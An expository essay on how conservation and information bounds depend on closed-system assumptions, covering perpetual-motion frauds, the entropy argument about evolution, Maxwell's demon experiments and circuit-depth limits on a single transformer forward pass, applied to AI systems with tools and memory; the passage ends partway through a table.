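# Closed-system assumptions in conservation bounds, and AI systems with tools and memory

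## Boundaries, exchanges and what a conservation bound says

A conservation bound is a limit on what a system can do, derived by tracking some quantity without knowing how the system works inside. Energy is the standard example. No process creates energy, so an engine cannot deliver more than its stored energy plus the energy it takes in. The second law of thermodynamics gives a similar limit for entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a body are compatible with what an observer can tell about it from outside. Processes can produce or move entropy, but they cannot destroy it.

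Computer scientists have proved limits on language models with similar arguments. They specify the model and its inputs, then derive what no model of that kind could output. Many of these proofs concern a single pass through the network, or one unchanging set of weights. The AI systems that people use also write out long reasoning, keep notes, search the web, run programs and exchange messages with other systems, so they gain information and computation in ways that the proofs leave out. Whether a limit still holds for such a system depends on where the proof's boundary lies and what crosses it in practice. Physicists have had this problem for longer, and their cases are easier to check.

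### The sealed box and the wire

Suppose an inventor claims that a turning shaft on a sealed box will drive a pump forever. A physicist can reject the claim without opening the box. The box holds a finite amount of energy, the pump keeps drawing on it, and no energy comes in, so the shaft must eventually stop. The argument is useful because it applies equally to magnets, falling weights and designs nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only if no energy enters the box.

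In 1812 Charles Redheffer charged the public in Philadelphia to see a supposed perpetual-motion machine, then moved to New York after inspectors exposed it. There the engineer Robert Fulton noticed that the machine ran unevenly, as if someone were cranking it. He pulled some boards off the wall beside it and found a catgut cord running to the floor above, where an old man was turning a crank. If the machine is treated as a closed system, conservation of energy implies that it must run down. Once the cord and the man's work are included, the machine can deliver at most the energy he puts in, less friction, and it easily meets that limit. Some exchanges are harder to spot than a cord. Cox's timepiece, an eighteenth-century clock, had no hidden wire and drew its power from changes in air pressure.

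Once there is a wire, the way to settle the matter is to measure the power it carries. In 1986 the US National Bureau of Standards tested a device whose inventor, Joseph Newman, claimed that it put out more power than its batteries supplied. The Patent and Trademark Office, then in a lawsuit with Newman, had asked for the test. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, measured the power flowing from the battery pack into the device and the power the device delivered to a resistor, without examining the theory behind the machine. After corrections, the output was between 27% and 67% of the input, depending on the load, the voltage and the wear of some insulating tape.

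Hebner and colleagues put most of their effort into the metering. The current came in sharp spikes that many instruments misread, so they measured each side in at least two ways, and they found that one of their own output set-ups overstated the power by about a tenth. They also checked the direction of the flow, in case the device was charging its batteries. If the boundary had enclosed the batteries, the box would have appeared to create energy, delivering power with no input until the charge ran out, without breaking any physical law.

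### What opening a system does to the law

Thermodynamics distinguishes three kinds of system by what can cross their boundaries. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A closed system exchanges energy but no matter, like a stoppered flask on a stove. An open system exchanges both, like a pot without a lid. Many physicists, however, use "closed" to mean "isolated".

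In a looser sense, a "closed-system assumption" is the assumption that nothing crosses the boundary except what the proof of a bound has counted. A proof about a language model may allow text to come in, but if it counts only the user's question, it still makes a closed-system assumption. That assumption doesn't cover a search result that arrives halfway through the work.

For any system, over any stretch of time, two balances hold:

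change in energy = energy in − energy out

change in entropy = entropy in − entropy out + entropy produced, where entropy produced ≥ 0

Heat that crosses the boundary at absolute temperature T carries entropy equal to the heat divided by T, so the same amount of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. Matter that crosses also carries entropy. The production term is never negative in any system. In an isolated system the flow terms vanish, so entropy never decreases. In every other system the flow terms remain and entropy may rise or fall, as Daniel Styer, a physicist at Oberlin College, points out in *Reply to creationwiki page "Pseudoscience in the American Journal of Physics"* (2014).

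The second law still holds when a system is open, but the entropy balance then needs terms for exchanges across the boundary. People often say that the law "applies only to closed systems", which some take to mean that open systems are exempt. The physicist Emory Bunn used the phrase in a blog post, *Entropy and evolution* (2008), and a reader objected that the law is universal. Bunn answered that he was referring to the formulation in which total entropy cannot fall, which does need the qualifier. Writing out the balance with the exchange terms resolves the disagreement.

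A heat pump shows how much the added terms can matter. A household unit may deliver three kilowatts of heat for every kilowatt of electricity, which looks like an efficiency of 300% to anyone who meters only the cable. The other two kilowatts come from the air outdoors. So the limit "no more heat out than electricity in" was never a limit on this machine. A new one takes its place. Let the pump use work W, draw heat Q₁ from outdoors at temperature T₁ and deliver heat Q₂ indoors at temperature T₂. Over a full cycle the pump returns to its starting state, so the energy balance gives Q₂ = Q₁ + W, and the entropy balance gives Q₁/T₁ ≤ Q₂/T₂. Together they yield

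Q₂/W ≤ T₂ / (T₂ − T₁)

With 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors, the limit is 293/20, or a little under fifteen units of heat per unit of work. The naive limit was therefore too low by a factor of nearly fifteen. Real pumps fall far short of the corrected limit, but no pump design can exceed it at those temperatures.

### A worked case: evolution and the second law

The best-known misuse of the second law is the argument that it forbids biological evolution, because entropy, or disorder, always increases while evolution produces ever more ordered organisms. *Entropy and evolution* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) quotes the creationist Henry Morris, who described this supposed growth in order as running "from atom to Adam". The argument wrongly treats the Earth as isolated. The Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat, and its entropy can fall if the outgoing radiation carries enough entropy away.

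The usual reply is that the Earth is an open system. Strictly, it is closer to a closed system, because it exchanges a great deal of energy but very little matter. The larger problem is that the reply establishes only that an exchange exists, not that it is large enough. If calculations had shown that the exchange was too small, evolution would have conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics.

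Styer (2008), in *Entropy and Evolution*, estimated how fast evolution lowers the entropy of life on Earth. The estimate assumes that every organism is a thousand times "more improbable" than its ancestor of a century ago, meaning that a thousandth as many microscopic arrangements fit its description. Boltzmann's formula sets entropy equal to k ln Ω, where Ω is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (J/K). The entropy of each organism would then fall by k ln 1000, or about 9.5 × 10⁻²³ J/K, per century. Dividing by the 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds in a century and multiplying by Styer's figure of 10³² organisms, most of them microbes, gives a decrease of about 3 J/K per second for all life on Earth.

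The figure first published was 302 J/K per second, which is the result of dividing by the number of seconds in a year instead of a century. Styer published an erratum in 2014, and Styer (2015), in *Remarks on Granville Sewell's treatment of "Entropy and Evolution"*, gives 3.02 J/K per second, compared with an entropy flow through the Earth of 4.20 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second. The hundredfold error doesn't affect the conclusion, because both figures are far smaller than that flow.

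A more serious objection concerns Styer's factor of a thousand, which he did not justify. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, argues that it is almost certainly far too small, because even a slight change to something as big as a cell alters the number of available arrangements by an enormous factor. An *E. coli* bacterium has some four million protein molecules of about 300 amino acids each. To build a protein, the cell must fix in place amino acids that could previously drift anywhere in the fluid. If each such step cuts the number of arrangements by a factor of only ten, which is much too low, building one protein reduces it by a factor of 10²⁹⁹, and building all of them reduces it by a factor of roughly 10 to the power of a billion. Spread over four billion years, this is a factor of 10²⁵ per century.

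Because entropy scales with the logarithm of these factors, replacing 10³ with 10²⁵ would raise Styer's estimate for such a bacterium only about eightfold. But 10²⁵ is a lower bound, since it leaves out every molecule except protein, and larger organisms would need a larger factor. An argument that rests on a guessed factor can't rule out a sceptic's objection that the true one is larger still.

Bunn therefore calculated an upper bound on the entropy reduction that life requires. The calculation starts with a dead Earth, identical to the real one except that every atom now in living things is in a simple molecule in the atmosphere. To make the living Earth, each atom is taken from the air and put in its exact present quantum state, so that the living matter has no entropy. Real life doesn't need this precision, so the actual entropy reduction is smaller. Fewer than 10⁴³ molecules are involved,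 even if the measured carbon is multiplied by a hundred to be safe, and the reduction is about 10k per molecule. The total is below 10⁴⁴ k, or roughly 10²¹ J/K.

The Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates almost the same power at about 300 K, so it exports 1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 300 = 4 × 10¹⁴ J/K of entropy every second. The incoming sunlight carries only about 2 × 10¹³ J/K per second, because the Sun's surface is at about 5,800 K. The difference, close to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ J/K per second, is the fastest rate at which the Earth's entropy could fall if nothing on Earth produced any. At that rate, the entire entropy decrease required for life, on the inflated estimate, would take a few weeks. Bunn rounds this up to 10⁷ seconds, which is still less than a year, while evolution had four billion years.

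Klauber (2009), in *Evolution and Earth's Entropy*, puts the two estimates in the same units. Averaged over the age of the Earth, Bunn's ceiling for life is about 10⁴ J/K per second, one part in forty billion of the entropy the Earth exports. Klauber also draws the boundary differently. Bunn had applied the law to the Earth, the Sun and their outgoing radiation together, so the sunlight never left the system. Klauber applied it to the Earth alone, and treated heat as arriving at the ground's daytime temperature and leaving at its nighttime temperature. These differ by only 5 °C, which reduces the allowance to about 2% of the flow, but that is more than 10¹² J/K per second, still a hundred million times the ceiling for life.

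Two choices in this accounting carry over to other bounds. Bunn leaves out the entropy the Earth's radiation would produce if it eventually came to equilibrium with the cold background of deep space. Including it would have made the case look stronger, since it is about a hundred times larger, but something that happens far away and in the distant future cannot drive evolution here. A channel counts only if what it carries can reach the process being bounded. Klauber notes an omission that favors the case: living things also create order outside their bodies, in cathedrals for example, and a census of biomass misses it. This omission is harmless with a margin of ten orders of magnitude but might matter with a margin of two.

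A more radical objection is that the question makes no sense. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) calls the identification of entropy with disorder "totally unfounded" and finds no relationship between evolution and the increase of entropy. If that is right, the creationist argument fails without any calculation. The objection affects Bunn's upper bound less than Styer's estimate, because Bunn assigns living matter the lowest entropy any matter can have and so doesn't need an organism's true entropy.

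None of these numbers explains why life arose, because a bound can rule a process out but gives no reason to expect a process that it allows. Critics have accused both physicists of assuming that evolution needs only a sufficient flow of energy. Styer replies that the original article had already rejected this assumption with the example of the Moon, where the second law holds and there is plenty of sunlight, but nothing evolves.

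### The balance for information

Many limits on AI systems concern information, and information has accounts of its own. The uncertainty about a quantity X, written H(X), is measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when Y has nothing to do with X, and equals H(X) when Y settles X completely.

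Suppose a clerk watches a fair coin land and telephones the result over a bad line, on which heads turns into tails, or tails into heads, one time in ten. The listener receives about 0.53 bits about the coin. If the listener passes the message on over another line just as bad, the next person gets about 0.32 bits. Nobody further along can do anything to bring the figure back up. The data-processing inequality is the general theorem. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

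I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Z can be the output of any procedure, however clever or long-running, so the theorem is as general as the argument about the sealed box. It also has the same weakness, which lies in the condition "only through Y".

Now let the listener ring the clerk a second time, with the errors on the two calls independent of each other. The two messages together carry about 0.74 bits about the coin. The theorem has not failed, because the second call is a fresh look at the source. The account simply has a new term:

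I(X;Y,Y′) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Y′|Y)

The last term is the information that the second message Y′ adds for someone who already has the first, here 0.21 bits. A message of n bits can add at most n bits. Entropy in physics and entropy in information theory are closely related, and the standard example of how one can compensate for the other is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts molecules using what it knows about them.

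The inequality does not limit what a system can work out. The product of two large primes contains complete information about both of them, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. A program that finds them creates no information about the primes, but its output is much more useful than the product to anyone who needs the factors. Limits on information and limits on computation must therefore be analyzed separately, and a channel that matters a great deal to one may be irrelevant to the other.

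### The parts of an AI system

These systems are built around a language model, a network whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the input goes once through all the network's layers to produce the next token, which the software adds to the text before running the next pass. The context window is the text the model can take in at once, up to a maximum length. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes and reads back before it answers. In retrieval, software fetches documents from a collection or the web and places them in the context window. A tool is a program, such as a calculator or code interpreter, that the model can start by writing a request and whose result comes back as text. Memory is whatever the system stores outside the context window for later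 use, and the context manager is the rule that determines which stored text enters the window at each step. Engineers call all the software around the model the harness. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it choose one action after another as it works on a task, and a run is everything the system does on one task, from the first input to the final output.

Whether something counts as an exchange depends on where the boundary is. If the boundary encloses a single forward pass, the chain of thought crosses it at every token, so limits on a forward pass need not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. If the boundary encloses a whole run, the chain of thought is internal, and the only inputs are the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results.

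The quantity in the bound matters just as much. If a model with fixed weights is asked for this morning's temperature in Oslo, neither a longer chain of thought nor a calculator gives it any more information about the temperature, but a single reading from a weather service may settle the question. If the task is to multiply two forty-digit numbers, the chain of thought and the calculator help, while the weather service is useless.

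### Five steps from a proof to a real system

The following procedure usually determines whether a proved limit applies to a system, or at least shows what is missing.

1. Name the quantity that the proof limits, and the boundary around it. The quantity might be bits about a source, the number of computing steps in sequence, or the set of problems that a device can solve at all. The boundary usually sits in the definitions and not in the headline of the theorem: "a transformer" may turn out to mean one forward pass at fixed numerical precision.

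2. List the channels that the real system has across that boundary. Include the ones that nobody designed as inputs, like the air pressure that wound Cox's clock, and the stores that were full before the run began, like Newman's batteries. A model's weights are such a store, and so is a memory file left over from last week.

3. Bound what each channel can carry, in the units of the limit. "It has tools" is the same kind of answer as "the Earth is an open system". A tool that returns a thousand bits adds at most a thousand bits about anything, however large the database behind it. Where the true flow is unknown, a deliberate overestimate is better than a plausible guess, for the reason that Bunn's ceiling was better than Styer's factor of a thousand.

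4. Derive the limit again for the larger system, with the new terms in place. It may vanish, as it would for a machine with an unlimited supply. It may change form, as the heat pump's did. Or the new terms may be so small that the old limit survives with a slightly different number in it. Intuition is a poor guide to which of these will happen, so the algebra is worth doing even when the answer seems obvious.

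5. Test it. Choose a task on which the old limit and the new one predict different results, and measure what crosses the boundary as carefully as what comes out. Then shut the channels one at a time. If closing a channel brings performance down to the old limit, that channel was carrying the difference. If performance stays above the old limit with every listed channel shut, then either the limit is wrong or there is a cord behind the wall.

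## Maxwell's demon and the price of information

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought of a way around the second law. A wall with a small hole in it divides a container of gas, and a tiny being watches the molecules and opens and closes the hole with a weightless slide. It lets only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One side heats up and the other cools, although the being does no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the being a demon.

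If the system includes only the gas, its entropy falls even though no heat leaves. This account omits the information that the demon gains about the molecules' motion and acts on. Physicists took more than a century to add a proper term for this information to the entropy balance, and some still disagree about what justifies that term.

Maxwell was not worried by his demon. Earman and Norton (1998), in *Exorcist XIV*, a critical history by two philosophers of physics, explain that he meant it to show that the second law is only statistical. He considered the law as true as the claim that someone who pours a glass of water into the sea cannot scoop the same water out again. Physicists began to worry in the early twentieth century, when they accepted that molecules cause the jitter of small particles seen under a microscope. Such fluctuations briefly lower entropy, and a suitable device might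 accumulate these decreases.

Marian Smoluchowski considered a one-way valve with a flap that molecules could push open from only one side. A flap light enough for a molecule to move is also light enough for its own heat to shake it open, so it lets molecules back through and fails to sort them. This argument ruled out one automatic demon, but a demon that could observe molecules and decide which to let through was harder to dismiss.

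### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single yes-or-no observation. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, describe the cycle as follows.

1. A box of volume V holds one molecule, which exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T.
2. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle of the box.
3. It looks to see which half the molecule is in. Both are equally likely, so it gains one bit.
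4. It uses the partition as a piston. If the molecule is on the left, the demon lets it push the piston slowly to the right-hand end, lifting a weight on the way. If the molecule is on the right, the piston goes left.
5. The molecule has the whole box again, and the cycle can restart.

A gas of one molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant (often written k_B). The work from step 4 is this pressure added up over the expansion:

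W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

At 300 K this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting a one-gram weight by a centimetre would take more than 10¹⁶ cycles.

The energy balances, because the surroundings supply as much heat as the engine delivers in work. But the surroundings lose k ln 2 of entropy in each cycle, and nothing in the description gains any. Kelvin's version of the second law forbids such a cycle, whose only effect is to turn heat from a single temperature into work. The engine's average output depends on step 3, because a demon that didn't look would attach the weight on the wrong side half the time and could gain no work on average.

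### Where the cost falls

Szilard concluded that the measurement must produce at least as much entropy as the demon saves. In 1951 Léon Brillouin proposed a mechanism for this. To see a molecule, the demon has to shine a light on it, and the light must stand out against the thermal radiation already in the box. Brillouin calculated that absorbing such light produces more entropy than the demon can save by acting on what it sees. But his calculation covered only measurement with light, and *The Physics of Information* (2007) recounts how people later invented devices that got around the measurement problem.

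In 1961 Rolf Landauer asked how much work it takes to reset a computer's memory, so that it holds 0 whatever it held before. A memory cell can itself be a box with one molecule in it, where left means 0 and right means 1. To reset the cell without looking, the demon pulls out the partition and pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston. This is Szilard's fourth step in reverse, and it takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which ends up as heat in the surroundings. Someone who already knew that the cell held a 1 could in principle move it to 0 with no net work, so the minimum applies only to a reset that has to work for either value.

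Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. He argued that copying the molecule's position into a blank memory is reversible, and so can in principle be done without dissipating energy. At the end of the cycle, however, the engine has returned to its starting state but the demon's memory still holds the reading. To complete the cycle, the demon must erase the reading, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, as much as the engine delivered.

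A demon with a large blank memory can postpone the work of erasing its readings. It can run a million cycles and extract a million times kT ln 2 of work while filling a million memory cells with old readings. Anyone who started watching halfway through would see a machine that appears to violate the second law. The blank memory is a resource supplied before the run began, like the charge in the batteries of Joseph Newman's device.

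Bennett's account became the standard one, but Sagawa and Ueda show that the cost need not fall on erasure. Let H be the uncertainty of the recorded outcome, I the mutual information between the reading and the molecule's true position, and ΔF_M the change in the memory's free energy when the demon writes the reading. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can become work at a fixed temperature. It equals energy minus temperature times entropy. The least work that each operation needs is then

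measurement: W_meas ≥ ΔF_M − kTH + kTI

erasure: W_eras ≥ −ΔF_M + kTH

both together: W_meas + W_eras ≥ kTI

In these formulas H and I are in natural units, so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the memory's two compartments are the same size, ΔF_M is zero, an error-free measurement can require no work, and erasure takes at least kT ln 2, as Bennett said. Suppose instead that the compartment for 1 is a quarter of the size of the compartment for 0, where the memory starts. To write a 1, the demon must squeeze the memory's molecule into a quarter of its former space, which takes kT ln 4 of work. That happens in half of all cycles, so measurement takes kT ln 2 on average, and the minimum work for erasure is zero. A designer can shift work between measurement and erasure, but the total is always at least kTI.

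### The repaired bound

For the engine by itself, Sagawa and Ueda's bound is

W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kTI

W_ext is the average work the demon extracts from the engine, and ΔF is the engine's final free energy minus its initial free energy, so −ΔF is the free energy the engine has used up. T is the temperature of the surroundings, and I is the mutual information between the demon's measurement result and the engine's state. If the demon learns nothing, I is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary second law for a system at one temperature.

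Szilard's engine returns to its starting state, so ΔF = 0. The molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the box, so an error-free measurement of which half it is in gives I = ln 2. The bound on extracted work is therefore kT ln 2, and the engine reaches it exactly.

The bound also covers a demon that makes mistakes. Suppose it misreads the side one time in ten, the same error rate as the clerk's telephone line, so that I is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 in natural units. If it always drove the piston all the way to the end, one time in ten it would crush the molecule against the wall, which takes work that grows without limit. It gets the most work on average by stopping when the side that should hold the molecule fills nine-tenths of the box. The average yield, in units of kT, is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, equal to the bound.

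A Maxwell's demon gets less work from each bit when it extracts work quickly. In *Maximum work extraction and implementation costs for non-equilibrium Maxwell's demons*, Sandberg, Delvenne and colleagues (2014) analyzed a demon that reads the noisy voltage on a capacitor and extracts work as fast as possible. This cools the capacitor, and in the steady state each bit yields only kT′ ln 2 of work, where T′ is the capacitor's lowered temperature. If the readings are accurate enough to keep the capacitor at half the temperature of its surroundings, the demon gets half the ideal work per bit.

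The same term explains where the entropy is at each moment. The entropy of the engine and memory together equals the sum of their separate entropies minus the information they share. For an ideal Szilard cycle with an equal-sided memory, in units of k ln 2, the accounts are:

| Stage | Engine | Memory | Shared information | Engine and memory together | Change in surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
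| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After expansion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| After erasure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 1 in every row. As the piston moves, the reading stops matching the molecule's position, so the joint entropy rises by one unit, offsetting the unit the surroundings lose as heat. Sagawa (2017), in *Second law, entropy production, and reversibility in thermodynamics of information*, concludes that measurement and feedback each obey the second law on their own, and that erasure is not needed to reconcile the demon with it. Erasure still matters if the machine is to run again.

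### What a bit is worth to a controller

The demon is one example of a feedback controller, a device that measures a system and chooses its action accordingly. A thermostat is another. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit for all such devices that involves neither heat nor temperature:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the amount by which a controller with feedback reduces uncertainty about the system's state. ΔH_open is the largest reduction a controller can achieve without observing the system. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C. Each bit the controller gathers increases the reduction by at most one bit.

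Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without measuring the switch, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty about its state, because a flipped random switch is still random. If the controller measures first and flips the switch only when it is on, the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. With a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the controller gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

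Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes explicit that ΔH_open must be the best blind result over all possible starting distributions, not just the actual one. A blind baseline measured only under ordinary conditions can be too low, which can make feedback look as if it breaks the theorem. Take a system with four equally likely states, 0 to 3, which is two bits of uncertainty. One action sends 0 and 1 both to 0 and leaves 2 and 3 alone. The other sends 2 and 3 both to 0, and moves 0 to 2 and 1 to 3. Either action, used blind, removes half a bit. A controller that measures only whether the state is below 2 can pick the action that is certain to end at 0, and so removes both bits. One bit of information appears to have removed an extra bit and a half. But either action can remove a full bit when the system is known to start in the right pair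 of states, so the correct value of ΔH_open is 1, and the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow at every step, so a controller needs a steady supply of information to keep them in check. If they grow by at least λ bits per step under every available action, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) treats control that runs continuously. In a steady state, the controller must create mutual information as fast as the system's own motion destroys it, and this rate sets a minimum on the heat the controller gives off.

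### Two demons in the laboratory

In *Information heat engine* (2010), Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues built the first working version of Szilard's idea. They joined two polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, and pinned the pair to a glass surface in liquid so that it could only rotate. Electric fields created an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers about 3kT high and an overall rise of about 1.1kT per turn. Left alone, the pair jittered at random and on average drifted down the stairs.

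Every 44 milliseconds a camera and computer measured the particle's angle. If heat had by chance carried the particle into a chosen region on the uphill side, the computer inverted the field, and the particle settled into a hollow further up. Otherwise the computer left the field unchanged. The researchers chose the region so that inverting the field there always lowered the particle's energy, which means the field was not pushing it uphill.

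With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between reading and response, the particle climbed. It was in the chosen region in 5.9% of cycles, so each reading carried an average of 0.22 natural units of information, or about a third of a bit. On average, the particle gained 0.062kT more free energy per cycle than the work done on it. The old second law allows no such excess, while the repaired bound allows up to 0.22kT, so the engine achieved 28% of the limit. Sagawa and Ueda give two reasons for the shortfall: the switching was abrupt, and the computer made no use of the readings taken when the particle was elsewhere. When the researchers made the delay much longer than the 10 milliseconds or so that the particle took to settle, it went down the stairs again, because although the camera still recorded its position, it had moved by the time the computer acted.

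Toyabe and colleagues treated their readings as free of error, so their experiment didn't test what happens as readings become less accurate. Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon*, tested this with an electron in place of the molecule. Two tiny metal islands, cooled to a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, served as the halves of the box, and a transistor detected which one held the extra electron. After each reading, the apparatus quickly lowered the energy of the island where the electron seemed to be, then slowly returned the two islands to equal energy. During the slow return, heat sometimes moved the electron to the higher-energy island, and the apparatus collected work from these jumps.

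The experimenters controlled the quality of the information by changing how much noise the filter on the detector signal let through. This varied the error rate from about 2% to 13%, which reduces the mutual information from 0.86 to 0.44 bits. They ran between 925 and 1,734 cycles at each setting. At the lowest error rate, the average yield approached 0.7kT ln 2. As errors became more common, the yield fell faster than the information did, because the apparatus kept responding as strongly as before. A wrong response used about 4.3kT of extra energy, about six times the most that a right one could yield.

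They also tested a stricter relation than the bound. Work varies randomly from cycle to cycle, and individual cycles can yield more than the limit. In theory, the average of exp(−W/kT − I) over all cycles should equal exactly 1, where W is the work done on the system in a cycle and I is the information value of that cycle's reading. The measured averages agreed with this within error at every noise setting. This agreement is better evidence for the information term than a yield below the limit, which an inefficient machine would also produce.

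### Is the rescue circular?

Earman and Norton (1999) posed a dilemma for everyone who had used information to save the second law. Because the demon is physical, it and the gas form a larger physical system. If that system is an ordinary thermal system, which obeys the second law, the demon must fail, and no one needs a theory of information to prove it. If it is not, a defender of the law needs a new principle, such as a minimum increase in entropy from measuring or erasing information, and has to support that principle without assuming the second law. Earman and Norton found no such support in the literature.

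The charge of circularity is easy to confirm. Bennett's summary of Landauer's proof says that clearing a memory lowers the hardware's entropy, then cites the second law to show that the surroundings must gain entropy. Earman and Norton also point to imaginary devices that break the law without processing any information. One is a force field, devised by two physicists named Zhang, in which the force on a molecule depends on its velocity. In theory it could drive a perpetual motion machine, yet it has no memory to erase. If nature contains no such fields, that is a fact about forces that could not have been predicted from the entropy produced by erasing information.

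In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett largely accepts that the principle restates the second law, but defends it as a useful explanation. *Illusory cracks in the second law of thermodynamics in quantum nanoelectronics* (2023) goes further, arguing that Bennett's argument reduces the question of whether any demon can work to whether anything can erase one bit while dissipating less heat than the principle requires. Erasing a bit is a simple process that physicists can study directly, and if something so simple broke the second law, violations would turn up everywhere. Nobody has seriously proposed a way to do it. This argument from experience gives the principle some of the independent support that Earman and Norton asked for, though not a proof.

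Minagawa, Mohammady and colleagues (2023), in *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics*, looked for the exact conditions under which the second law with information terms holds in quantum physics. They criticized Sagawa and Ueda's quantum derivation for relying on assumptions that are mostly incompatible with one another, and derived a version without them. Their version uses a different measure of information, which gives the same values in the cases Sagawa and Ueda treated. The theorem is universal in the sense that any process of measurement, feedback and erasure that is compatible overall with the ordinary second law also obeys the law with information terms.

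But the theorem assumes the ordinary second law. Minagawa and colleagues constructed measurements that the axioms of quantum theory permit and that lower the joint entropy of the system and the demon. With such a measurement, a demon could do all the work that erasure requires and still gain work overall. They conclude that the second law is logically independent of quantum theory and that it restricts which measurements can exist. Earman and Norton were therefore right, as a matter of logic, that the work required for erasure cannot by itself protect the second law.

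Norton also argues against the demon from mechanics. *The Simplest Exorcism of Maxwell's Demon* assumes that the demon and gas together follow Hamiltonian dynamics, the standard form of the laws of motion for systems that conserve energy. Such motion preserves the total volume of any set of possible states. A successful demon would have to move nearly all the states a gas can be in into the small set in which one side is hot and the other cold, which volume preservation rules out. This argument doesn't use the concept of information. Sagawa notes in a review that physicists have also derived the second law for small systems from Hamiltonian dynamics, given surroundings in thermal equilibrium, and from standard models of random thermal motion. The bound with the information term follows from the same kind of physics, so it doesn't depend on Landauer's principle.

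*Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) sides with Norton against Bennett but attributes the entire entropy increase to measurement, and Kastner (2026), in *Maxwell's Demon*, bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker hold that a demon is compatible with all known principles of mechanics, according to *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022). These disputes are about why the second law holds and which operation increases entropy, and they don't affect the experimental measurements on beads and electrons.

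### With the demon outside or inside

Earman and Norton's first option, that the combined system simply obeys the second law, is enough to rule out perpetual motion. It doesn't tell anyone how high a bead can climb when a camera is watching it. For that, the boundary has to go around the engine alone, and the law needs its information term:

engine alone: W_ext ≤ −ΔF + kTI

engine and demon: W_ext − W_meas − W_eras ≤ −ΔF

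Both are true of the same machine, and the second follows from the first because measuring and erasing together take at least kTI of work. If the demon is outside the system, its information counts as an input, just as fuel would. If the demon is inside, the information passes between two parts of the system and drops out of the total, but the work of measuring and erasing is counted.

The energy balance depends enormously on where the boundary is drawn. Toyabe's bead gained about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts beyond the work done on it. If the computer that watched it drew 100 watts, it used about 10²² times as much, so the whole apparatus was useless as a power source. However, none of the computer's power had to reach the bead as work, and Toyabe and colleagues suggest using feedback to drive tiny machines that nobody can power directly. Sandberg and colleagues proved that any physical version of their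 own demon needs an external power supply, even though the ideal one appears to run on measurements alone. The first law, with a measured value of I, is suited to working out what the bead can do, while the second law is suited to working out how much energy the laboratory must supply, including the computer's electricity.

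## One forward pass and the chain of thought

In the best-known limits on language models, the system is a single forward pass, which takes in any text and outputs one token. These limits restrict how many computation steps can happen in sequence during that pass.

### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

Each layer updates a list of numbers for every position in the text. These updates happen at the same time, and each can draw on what the layer below computed for earlier positions. A longer prompt gives every layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers, so in a model with L layers, information still passes through only L updates in sequence.

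Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, in which gates turn input bits into output bits without loops. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, so a circuit can count in a single layer.

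William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a forward pass stays within TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem with its three conditions: the number of layers is fixed, the context length is at most polynomial in n, and the model stores each number in at most a constant multiple of log n bits. Under those conditions, a shallow circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, including sums over all positions, and a stack of a fixed number of such circuits is still shallow.

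With log n bits of precision, a model can represent an average over n positions accurately enough to count, but with a constant number of bits it can't, and the forward pass is in AC0, the class without majority gates. Sixteen-bit numbers fit either description, since 16 is a constant and also equals log₂ n when n is 65,536.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Can solve | Cannot solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
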